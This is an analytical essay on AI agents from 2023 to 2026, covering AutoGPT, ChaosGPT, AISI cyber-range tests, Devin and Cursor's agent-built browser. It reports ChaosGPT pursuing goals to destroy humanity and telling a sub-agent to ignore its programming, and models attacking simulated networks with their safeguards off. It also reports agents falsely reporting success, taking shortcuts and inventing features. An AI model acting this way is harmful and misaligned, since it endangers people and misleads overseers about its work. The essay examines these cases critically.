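AutoGPT's fall from 14.4% to almost nothing on level 2 questions is what compounding errors would produce, although those questions were also harder in other ways. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is more damaging, because AutoGPT did slightly better than the bare model on the short questions but worse on the longer ones, for which Richards had built it. Choosing GPT-4's tools by hand helped far more than the loop did, so part of the fault lay with the scaffold. But no GPT-4 setup answered a single level 3 question.

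ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested for abilities closer to those people feared that spring. Its *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes tests of whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. The researchers built four simple agents from language models and tools and gave them 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Their caution was sensible, and few commentators on AutoGPT distinguished as carefully between what agents could do and what they might do soon.

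### What people expected in April 2023

Swyx was the most enthusiastic. He listed four "killer apps" of recent AI, such as text and image generation, and said autonomous agents were the fifth and already "here". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had also led Tesla's AI work, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Prompt engineering means wording a model's instructions, so Karpathy was describing only a new way to use existing models. He also said that the models do not know their own limits, can barely do mental arithmetic, and may go wrong after an unlucky sample.

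Swyx also had reservations. He wrote that continuous mode was very likely to go wrong, and that reliable planning would probably need better models. He compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015. He thought people would gradually hand over the steering, then the monitoring, during the next decade, and would trust agents enough for one person to run many only in the decade after that. His predictions also included "AI social networks", nearly three years before Moltbook.

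Press coverage was more cautious, though not dismissive. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI was definitely not AGI but was still an impressive and important addition. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that such agents could be hard to control and much more powerful than language models alone, but that the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI. The investor Nathan Benaich said it would matter which tasks agents suited and how robust they proved once many people used them. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* said that general-purpose agents could do little beyond making lists, and that users who got working code out of BabyAGI had needed "quite a lot of handholding".

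The software engineer Matt Rickard made the clearest forecast, in *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*. He described the promise as software that takes a goal and replaces developers, assistants and other white-collar workers. He predicted that "complete" autonomy of this kind was at least ten years away, and he too pointed to self-driving cars, where people had been over-optimistic. He listed nine missing things. The first was a reliable way to turn instructions into actions. Most of the others were infrastructure, including safe environments for running generated code, rules about what an agent may do, and workflows that repair themselves.

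Cost was also on the list. Rickard assumed a prompt of 8,000 tokens at 5 cents per thousand, or 40 cents a prompt. At that price, an agent sending one prompt a second for a working year of 2,087 hours would cost $3,005,280. This was close to a worst case, since no agent of the time worked that fast, and O'Dell paid less than 20 cents for a couple of hours.

### From scaffolds to trained agents

Lee writes that most people had abandoned both programs by the end of 2023. Developers had spent months giving the loops better memory and more tools, but the model inside them had learned mainly to continue text that people had written, and had not learned to act over many steps.

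Lee uses a 2009 experiment to explain the difficulty. Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a neural network to copy his steering. The network drove well until it drifted a little from the path Ross would have taken. His recordings contained few examples of how to get back, so it drifted further and eventually left the track. A language model in a loop has a similar problem. Its training text contains plenty of finished essays and programs, but far fewer records of an agent that opens the wrong file, notices the mistake and tries something else.

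Models get that practice through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a program checks each outcome, for instance by testing the code the model wrote. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If an attempt goes wrong partway but still succeeds, training reinforces the recovery along with the other steps. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog on language models, quotes Karpathy's review of 2025, which describes this method as the year's major new stage of training. According to Karpathy, models trained on tasks with checkable answers learned by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they solved it.

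In early January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, felt like an inflection point. The improvement was incremental, but agents could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems, as one would expect when errors compound. Agents still used AutoGPT's basic design, a loop with tools and a history, and the main change was that models had become better at using it.

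### The forecasts against the figures of 2026

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on 18 November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, which count only tasks that the agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
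|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone. OpenAI was also assessing its own products, on tasks its staff thought worth delegating.

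Even so, this is far better than AutoGPT's performance on GAIA, where it failed nearly every question that needed more than about five steps. Taken literally, the claim on AutoGPT's page that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set" was false in 2023. Within about three years, agents could complete a large share of many-step software tasks unaided. These figures don't measure progress on Richards's original example, an AI that builds a business and makes its owner richer.

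The enthusiasts were therefore right about the direction and wrong to say that agents had arrived. More surprisingly, swyx's timetable was too slow in one respect, since he did not expect one person to run many agents until the decade after 2033. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. One would expect this to happen first at an AI laboratory, but it still happened years before swyx's date.

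Rickard's forecast runs until 2033, and his standard was complete autonomy. Agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that experts choose to give them, so they do not meet it. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but "led" means doing most of a task under human supervision. Rickard was right that partial autonomy would be useful long before complete autonomy.

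Rickard's ten-year minimum nevertheless looks too long for software, given how fast these figures moved in 2026. Cost has also been a weaker obstacle than he feared. His hypothetical agent would have cost about $11,500 per working day. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, often with several agents running. OpenAI evidently considers these large sums worth spending. Rickard also expected self-repairing infrastructure to help agents recover from errors, but much of that ability came from training the model. Chen had put better models on his own list that spring and called them "a must-have", although he could only guess that the next generation might be enough.

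## ChaosGPT, April 2023: an agent told to destroy humanity

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user posted a YouTube video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It lasted about 25 minutes and showed a modified copy of AutoGPT running. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes and trends, records more than 119,000 views.

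The user named the program ChaosGPT and made it a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The user also gave it five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people and become immortal. It had AutoGPT's usual tools and ran in continuous mode. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reports that the software's warning in the video calls this mode "potentially dangerous".

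### Two tweets and some web searches

The model first wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. Futurism, a technology news site, quotes its three-step plan: search Google for such weapons, write an article about the results, and design strategies for using the weapons in its long-term planning. In the self-criticism field, it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. AutoGPT normally filled in these same fields for any goal, including harmless ones.

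The search found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The plan included no steps for acquiring such a bomb. The model next proposed tweeting about the Tsar Bomba to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also wrote that it needed more power first and that manipulating people was the best way to get it, provided it stayed within the law.

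The program then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that this agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. When that didn't work, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. One exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI's safety training could lead a model to refuse a direct request and still fail when the model was assigned a character.

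By the time Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect outside the video had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One described humans as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence", and the other was a question about what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba.

Reports differ on which model ran the program. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5. IFLScience quotes AutoGPT's makers calling their software "driven by GPT-4", but they were describing AutoGPT in general, not this run. Vice mentions GPT-3.5 only as the model behind the second agent, so The Decoder may have confused the two, or the user may have run everything on the cheaper model. A failure by GPT-3.5 would be weaker evidence about the best models of April 2023, though probably only slightly, since AutoGPT did badly on GAIA even with GPT-4.

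### A harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and its origin

The video made it easy to confuse whether an agent has a harmful goal with where the goal came from and whether the agent can achieve it. ChaosGPT had a harmful goal because a person typed one in, and it had almost no ability to achieve that goal.

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns goals that nobody chose. Vice mentions the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with the harmless task of making paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources and kills everyone as a side effect. ChaosGPT is no evidence for or against that possibility, because a person gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Just as GPT-3's answers to Janelle Shane did not show that it was a squirrel, ChaosGPT's talk of chaos and dominance does not show that the model wanted either.

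An agent can also be capable without having a harmful goal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, though nobody had told them to harm the systems' owners. Better control over what a model does unprompted helps with agents like these, but an agent whose user wants to cause damage requires limits on what the model will do when asked.

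### Ridicule, and the argument from a single malicious user

The press mostly found ChaosGPT funny. Vice observed that humanity was still here, and its writer disagreed with a member of AutoGPT's online community who had posted the video with the comment "This is not funny". Futurism found it "refreshing" to see the program fall so short, but called the experiment worrying because of the human motives behind it. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user made the more practical criticism that people who used such loops to automate work they did not understand would lose control of it.

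*AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, took the episode more seriously. It agreed that ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to operate dangerous weapons. But it argued that if someone builds AI that can cause severe harm, one person asking for that harm is enough to bring it about. It called this an example of the "unilateralist's curse". The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had introduced that term for situations where well-meaning people each decide separately whether to act, so the one with the most mistaken judgement acts for everyone. The newsletter's argument is simpler because it requires only one person with bad intentions.

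The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose N people can use an agent, each has a probability q of asking it to cause serious harm, and each such attempt succeeds with probability s. If the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q·s)ᴺ

With ten million users and a one-in-a-million chance that any of them asks, about ten people will try, and the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. These figures are invented, but they show how much then depends on s:

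| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 99% |

The Center for AI Safety was therefore right that good intentions among nearly all users offer little protection once an agent is capable and public. ChaosGPT is decent evidence that somebody will tell an agent to destroy humanity, since somebody did within a week. The user may have been joking, but a capable agent could do the same damage whether or not the instruction was serious.

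The weak point is the step from a capable agent to a successful attempt. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can also watch for misuse and close accounts. ChaosGPT sent its requests through OpenAI's paid interface, so OpenAI could have cut it off. The potential victims can defend themselves, and may have capable agents of their own. Some kinds of harm also require materials, money or accomplices that a program cannot easily obtain. Each of these lowers s. But attempts are not really independent, because a flaw that lets one attempt past a safeguard may work for everyone who learns of it.

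Developers lose most of this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI found a smaller gap when it repeated the measurement with models up to February 2026, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that followed. If they do, a company's safeguards mainly give defenders more time, and the argument depends on whether defenders use it well.

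### What a harmless failure can tell anyone

One objection to publicising attempts like ChaosGPT is that they may make people complacent. People who laughed at it were right about its abilities in April 2023, but they could easily conclude that an agent with such a goal would always be ridiculous. Its failure doesn't support that conclusion. ChaosGPT was almost certain to fail whether dangerous agents were three years away or fifty, so the failure should barely have changed anyone's estimate of when such agents would arrive.

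What a sceptic could learn from the video depends on why they are sceptical. It offers no evidence that AI systems will acquire harmful goals of their own, because the user supplied this one. It also gives no reason to expect that agents will become capable, because this was another incapable agent. It is some evidence that people would be reckless enough to give an agent such an instruction, but the user could see that the program was feeble and might not have given a capable one the same instruction.

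ChaosGPT was equally unhelpful to people already worried about AI. Its text was alarming, but any sceptic could reply that the program had done what it was told and that nothing bad had happened. A demonstration that caused real damage would answer the second point, but the damage would be unacceptable. In a controlled test, testers avoid this problem by giving an agent a harmful task on a simulated target, with safeguards off, and measuring whether it succeeds.

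### Agents and network attacks in 2026

AISI runs such tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent can attempt an attack without harming anyone. The range it used in early 2026, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network, and a full attack takes 32 steps. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

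AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, and the builders did not deliberately include a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help.

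| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures, and its title refers to the fastest run. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said he had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

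*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

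That error is the most serious reservation, because it weakened the defences the test was meant to measure. The range still wasn't easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is a reasonable judgement of what the models can do with safeguards off, but it does not show that they would do as well against a company whose staff were watching.

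As with ChaosGPT, the testers gave the models an objective but no instructions on how to reach it, and the models planned and carried out the steps themselves. Under OpenAI's definition, a model with "Critical" cyber capability can devise and execute new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached that level.

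Other measurements also show improvement, with some limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by an outside security company on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Later models surpassed the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

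Agents thus first completed an attack on a weakly defended simulated network about three years after ChaosGPT, and on a hardened one after three years and eight months. These lead times are for one kind of harmful ability, which is far more limited than the one in the video's title. No test has shown an agent that could destroy humanity, and breaking into a company's network is not a step towards that in any straightforward sense.

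The change became visible outside the laboratory within weeks. In late September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing security fixes at a record rate, but that attacks had not yet risen to match. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining agent software originally written for legitimate security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agents searched more quickly and thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run.

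This partly supports the argument about a single malicious user. Public access gave capable agents to people who meant harm, and they used them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. But the harm it describes comes from many attackers doing familiar things faster, not from one person causing a catastrophe. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agents are also noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

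## Devin, March 2024: the "AI software engineer"

Scott Wu, chief executive of the ten-person start-up Cognition, announced Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024). Devin was the next agent to attract as much attention as AutoGPT. Anyone could download AutoGPT and see how it failed, but only selected users could try Devin for its first nine months. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser, and short videos showed it building a website, fixing a bug in an open-source project and training a model.

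Wu wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". If errors compound as they did for AutoGPT, an agent can finish a 1,000-decision task half the time only if it makes a fatal mistake on no more than about one decision in 1,400. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* records that the announcement also included a claim that Devin had passed job interviews at unnamed AI companies. Outsiders could check a benchmark score and a video of a freelance job, but not the interview claim.

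### What SWE-bench tests

The benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a GitHub issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, with the code change a programmer made to resolve it. That change had to include at least one automatic test that failed beforehand and passed afterwards.

An agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and edits the code without seeing the new tests. The scoring software then adds and runs those tests, and the agent gets credit only if they all pass. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes an issue that asked for a new option in all the functions that load a library's datasets. Devin added the option to several functions but missed two, so it got no credit.

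Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, with a limit of 45 minutes per problem. It removed the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix, and inspected the successful runs by hand for copying. Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.86%. Chance variation in a sample that size gives a range of roughly 11 to 17%, so testing only a quarter made little difference. The score was sound as a literal claim, and Cognition also published Devin's edits, which let outsiders run the tests on them.

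Cognition acknowledged that Devin's score was not strictly comparable with earlier results. The previous best was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2 working with a program that picked the files to edit, and Claude 2 reached 4.80% when it was told the right files. Devin could explore the project, run its code and correct its mistakes, which neither Claude 2 setup allowed, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Cognition did not name the models inside Devin, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from them and how much from the scaffold.

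In a further experiment, Cognition gave Devin the new tests along with the issue, and Devin solved 23 of 100 problems. People who delegate work can rarely define success that precisely.

### The job on Upwork

Wu posted that Cognition had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too". Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers. The accompanying video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer vision model, then compiling a report.

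In April 2024 Carl Brown, the software engineer behind the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video comparing this with what the client had requested. The client wanted to run the models in a particular repository and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a server rented from Amazon. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the sentence about running the models and told it to "figure it out". Devin did not write the instructions the client had requested.

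The video also showed Devin finding and fixing an error in a file it had created itself, though the file appeared to be part of the client's repository. Brown pointed out that the repository already contained instructions that worked after a one-line change, so most of Devin's code was unnecessary. He did the job the client wanted in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran over many hours and into the next day. The delay is the least serious of these problems, since a cheap agent could work overnight. It matters more that Devin did not produce the instructions the client had asked for.

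Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown as finding what Devin had done "kind of impressive". But Brown objected to Cognition's promise that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work, which he called "just a lie". The evidence supports him on both points. An agent that could install unfamiliar software and get a model running was a real advance on AutoGPT, which had got stuck on a missing file. The video doesn't show the work the client had ordered or any payment. Neither 80 Level's article nor Tangermann's includes a reply from Cognition to Brown's criticism.

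As the claims spread, people also conflated them. *Breakthrough in AI agents*, a forum post, includes a summary by the language model Claude 3 Opus that credits Devin with completing real-world coding tasks on Upwork. Someone inserted "13.8% of" as a correction, but that figure measures performance on GitHub issues, not freelance jobs.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, at a starting price of $500 a month. The most detailed independent check, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), followed within weeks. They used Devin for a month at Answer.AI, a research laboratory that often tries out programming tools, gave it 20 tasks from their own work, and published their notes on each.

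| Type of task | Success | Unclear | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The first task went very well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, read the documentation for both services by itself, and guided its user through the menus needed to grant access. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. When the team asked it to connect two other applications, a seemingly very similar job, it produced code so tangled that they gave up on it.

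Some failures wasted hours or days. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and invented features that would have made it possible. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a new feature for several hours, then wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. Devin also delivered a colour theme that did nothing, which was easy to miss because the default settings already produced the right colours.

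Husain and colleagues worried more about being unable to predict which tasks would work than about the number of failures. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks on existing code, but the trial was too small to establish a rule. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, all three would have missed those nine about one time in seven. Three of the nine also involved nbdev, an unusual tool for writing software in notebooks. Even if Devin did reliably fail on existing code, knowing that would not have helped predict which new projects would succeed.

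A smaller trial had a similar outcome. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI reports giving Devin ten tasks on a chat application, which cost $212. Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly at another. Neither trial was a controlled experiment, and both teams were new to the product. But both trials tested Devin on work the teams needed done, which neither the benchmark nor the video could do.

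### Why unpredictable success saves little time

An agent that succeeds 15% of the time sounds as though it should save some work. Suppose a task takes a person time T, the agent succeeds with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes time c. If the person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, handing it over saves time on average only when

p · T > c

In this example, 20 tasks would take 90 minutes each by hand, or 30 hours in total, and each attempt by the agent takes 30 minutes of explaining and checking. These times are invented, but the success rate is Answer.AI's, with unclear results counted as failures.

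| How the person uses the agent | Total working time |
|---|---|
| Does everything by hand | 30 hours |
| Hands over all 20 tasks, and 3 succeed | 35.5 hours |
| Hands over only the 3 that will succeed | 27 hours |
| Hands over all 20 tasks, and 12 succeed | 22 hours |

The same agent saves its user three hours if the user can predict which tasks it will complete, and loses them five and a half hours if they can't. With these times, an agent whose successes the user can't predict must complete more than a third of its tasks to be worth using. The calculation also favors Devin, because it assumes that the user notices every failure within half an hour.

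This is the main reason an accurate score and a genuine recording could both mislead people about how useful Devin is at work. A failure on SWE-bench has no consequences, and checking a solution takes no human effort because someone has already described the problem and written the tests. The tests also don't measure whether a colleague could understand the code, which was one of Answer.AI's chief complaints. A video leaves out the failures and the time spent choosing a suitable job. Someone had typed "road damage" into the search box on Upwork, which suggests that Cognition was looking for a particular kind of task. 80 Level rightly called such selection normal for promotional material, but it leaves the viewer unable to estimate p.

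In a later talk, *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE*, Wu (2025) gave a similar account of what made Devin useful. He said its first widely adopted use was repetitive migrations, such as converting thousands of files from one programming language to another. The user can write down the procedure once, and a program can check each result, so c is small. He argued that occasional success at something harder was no help when the same steps had to work on perhaps 10,000 files.

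His dates also make the launch claims look premature. By his account, Devin became useful for small bugs and features, the kind a manager might give an intern, in late summer and early autumn 2024, and for broader bugs later that autumn. The launch post had shown it fixing bugs in mature projects in March. His dates may themselves be too early, given what Answer.AI and Liquid AI found that winter. As late as June 2025, he described taking on an entire project as the next frontier, though most people would expect that of a software engineer.

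Users also learned how to work with Devin. By April 2025 the engineer at Liquid AI had kept the subscription after all. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) explains that the engineer had learned to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of a job, and to divide a large function into small ones that it could test separately. Devin was useful about a year after launch, but this depended on an engineer who knew how to divide the work.

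### Scores, customers and a 260-digit number

Agents' scores on SWE-bench then rose so far that the test stopped being informative. Most developers began reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. By 2026 the best agents solved nearly all of them.

Cognition had noticed two further weaknesses in March 2024. The projects are so popular that models will have seen their code in training, and often the published fixes too. Some tests in the original set are also impossible to pass honestly, such as one that requires an error message whose exact wording appears nowhere in the issue. A model that gets such a problem right has very probably memorised the answer, so a higher score can be evidence that the benchmark is measuring ability less accurately. Screening helps with the unfair tests, but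 it cannot remove a public fix from a model's training data. Scores drop again on newer tests, and gentic.news' *Devin* lists 40.08% for one of Cognition's own models on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

The models behind Devin have changed. Devin now selects among models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cognition, according to Cognition's *Devin Cloud*. In a customer story, Anthropic credits one change of model, to Claude Sonnet 3.6, with a 3.5-fold increase in the number of Devin's changes that users accepted each week. Anthropic was advertising its own product, and Cognition may have improved other things at the same time, but the claim fits what happened after AutoGPT, when agents improved more from better models than from better loops.

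Cognition's revenue has clearly grown. Turing Post put its annualized revenue at $492 million in May 2026. On 3 December, Cognition (2026) put the figure at over $1.4 billion and announced that investors had valued the company at $78 billion. It also said that Citi had deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers, and that users were merging 95% more of Devin's changes each day than in September. Merged changes are better evidence than GitHub stars, because somebody has to accept each one. But Cognition didn't say how many changes were merged, and some of its revenue comes from Windsurf, a code editor it bought in 2025. The growth is barely visible in public projects, where the tracker Amplifying attributed only two of 1,805 recent changes to Devin. However, Amplifying's figures exclude private company code, where Devin does much of its work.

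Agents that carry out assigned programming tasks were therefore in wide commercial use within about two and a half years of Devin's launch. Calling any of them a software engineer is more questionable, since the customers still employ thousands of people to direct them.

In September 2026 Devin was involved in factoring RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, or 862 bits. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had factored it. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one. *New RSA number factored* described RSA-260 as the largest RSA number factored up to then. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Anyone can check the answer by dividing RSA-260 by the 130-digit factor that Lu published.

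Devin's part in it is harder to establish. An early report in Scientific American said that Lu had apparently used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts. In an account Cognition published on 9 September, Lu said he used Devin to develop and run software that did the factoring on graphics processors. This is difficult engineering, far beyond anything in the 2024 videos. But the division confirms only that the factors are right. For how much of the work Devin did and how much Lu directed, we have only the word of Cognition and its engineer, as with the Upwork job.

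## A web browser and a C compiler built by agents, early 2026

Devin's launch videos showed a single agent on small jobs. On 14 January 2026 Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding start-up Cursor, announced a much larger project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser, FastRender, and had written over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post had over 6 million views when Fortune published Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

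A browser reads a page's HTML, which defines its structure, and its CSS, which defines its appearance. It then works out where everything goes and draws the page. It also has to run the JavaScript programs that most pages contain. Lin chose a browser because the task is huge but public standards describe it in detail, and because anyone can see how well it works.

### Planners, workers and a judge

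Lin began with a single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, and repeatedly nudged it to "keep going". It lost track of the work and often reported success when it was far from finished. He then tried many agents of equal rank, which coordinated through a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file, claim a task and unlock the file. Agents often failed to unlock it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three would. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

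A hierarchy worked better. Planner agents studied the code and created tasks, and they could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker agent took one task, finished it and submitted the change, ignoring the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. The roles came largely from instructions, as they had in BabyAGI, but the models were far better. Lin found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept its focus over long periods, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. In a February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he explains that he later dropped the judge because the agents were reasonably good at finishing their work without one.

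In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it, but Lin changed the instructions during the project as he saw what went wrong. The claim of a week without human intervention is therefore true of the run but not of the whole project.

### The published code did not build

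Cursor put the code on GitHub, and outsiders soon tried to run it. On 16 January the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to compile the code into a runnable program had stopped with 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits, or saved changes, compiled cleanly, and the code came without build instructions. Lin had never explicitly said that the browser worked, but he had shown it on video and written of "real progress on ambitious projects", which embedding-shapes argued gave the impression of a working prototype.

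Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the system sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had at the time of his post, but that it did converge. He said he had since added a newer version that fixed the build. In February he explained that he had deliberately accepted a small, steady rate of errors. When he required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. He concluded that such a project needs a separate, regularly repaired copy for release.

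This explanation is plausible. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, the last 100 of nearly 30,000 commits could represent as little as six minutes of work, so embedding-shapes had too little evidence to suggest that the browser had never compiled. But Cursor had invited people to explore code that did not compile, and one attempt to build it would have revealed the problem.

Another Hacker News user asked Lin what he had done to repair the build and who had made certain commits. If an engineer fixed it by hand, the agents did not produce the working version entirely on their own. In February, Lin called the agents' work "almost entirely runnable without human intervention", a more modest claim than the launch publicity had made.

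Willison independently checked the browser on 19 January by following the new instructions, and got a working window (Willison, 2026). "Kind of works" was a fair description of this version. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once.

### How much was "from scratch"

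Truell had also claimed that the project had more than 3 million lines, with a "from-scratch" rendering engine that included HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript virtual machine, which runs a page's programs. The Hacker News user nindalf compared this claim with the code's list of outside libraries and called FastRender "just servo" with extra steps. The list included html5ever and cssparser, which come from Servo, an existing browser engine that Mozilla started, and rquickjs, which gives Rust programs access to the existing JavaScript engine QuickJS.

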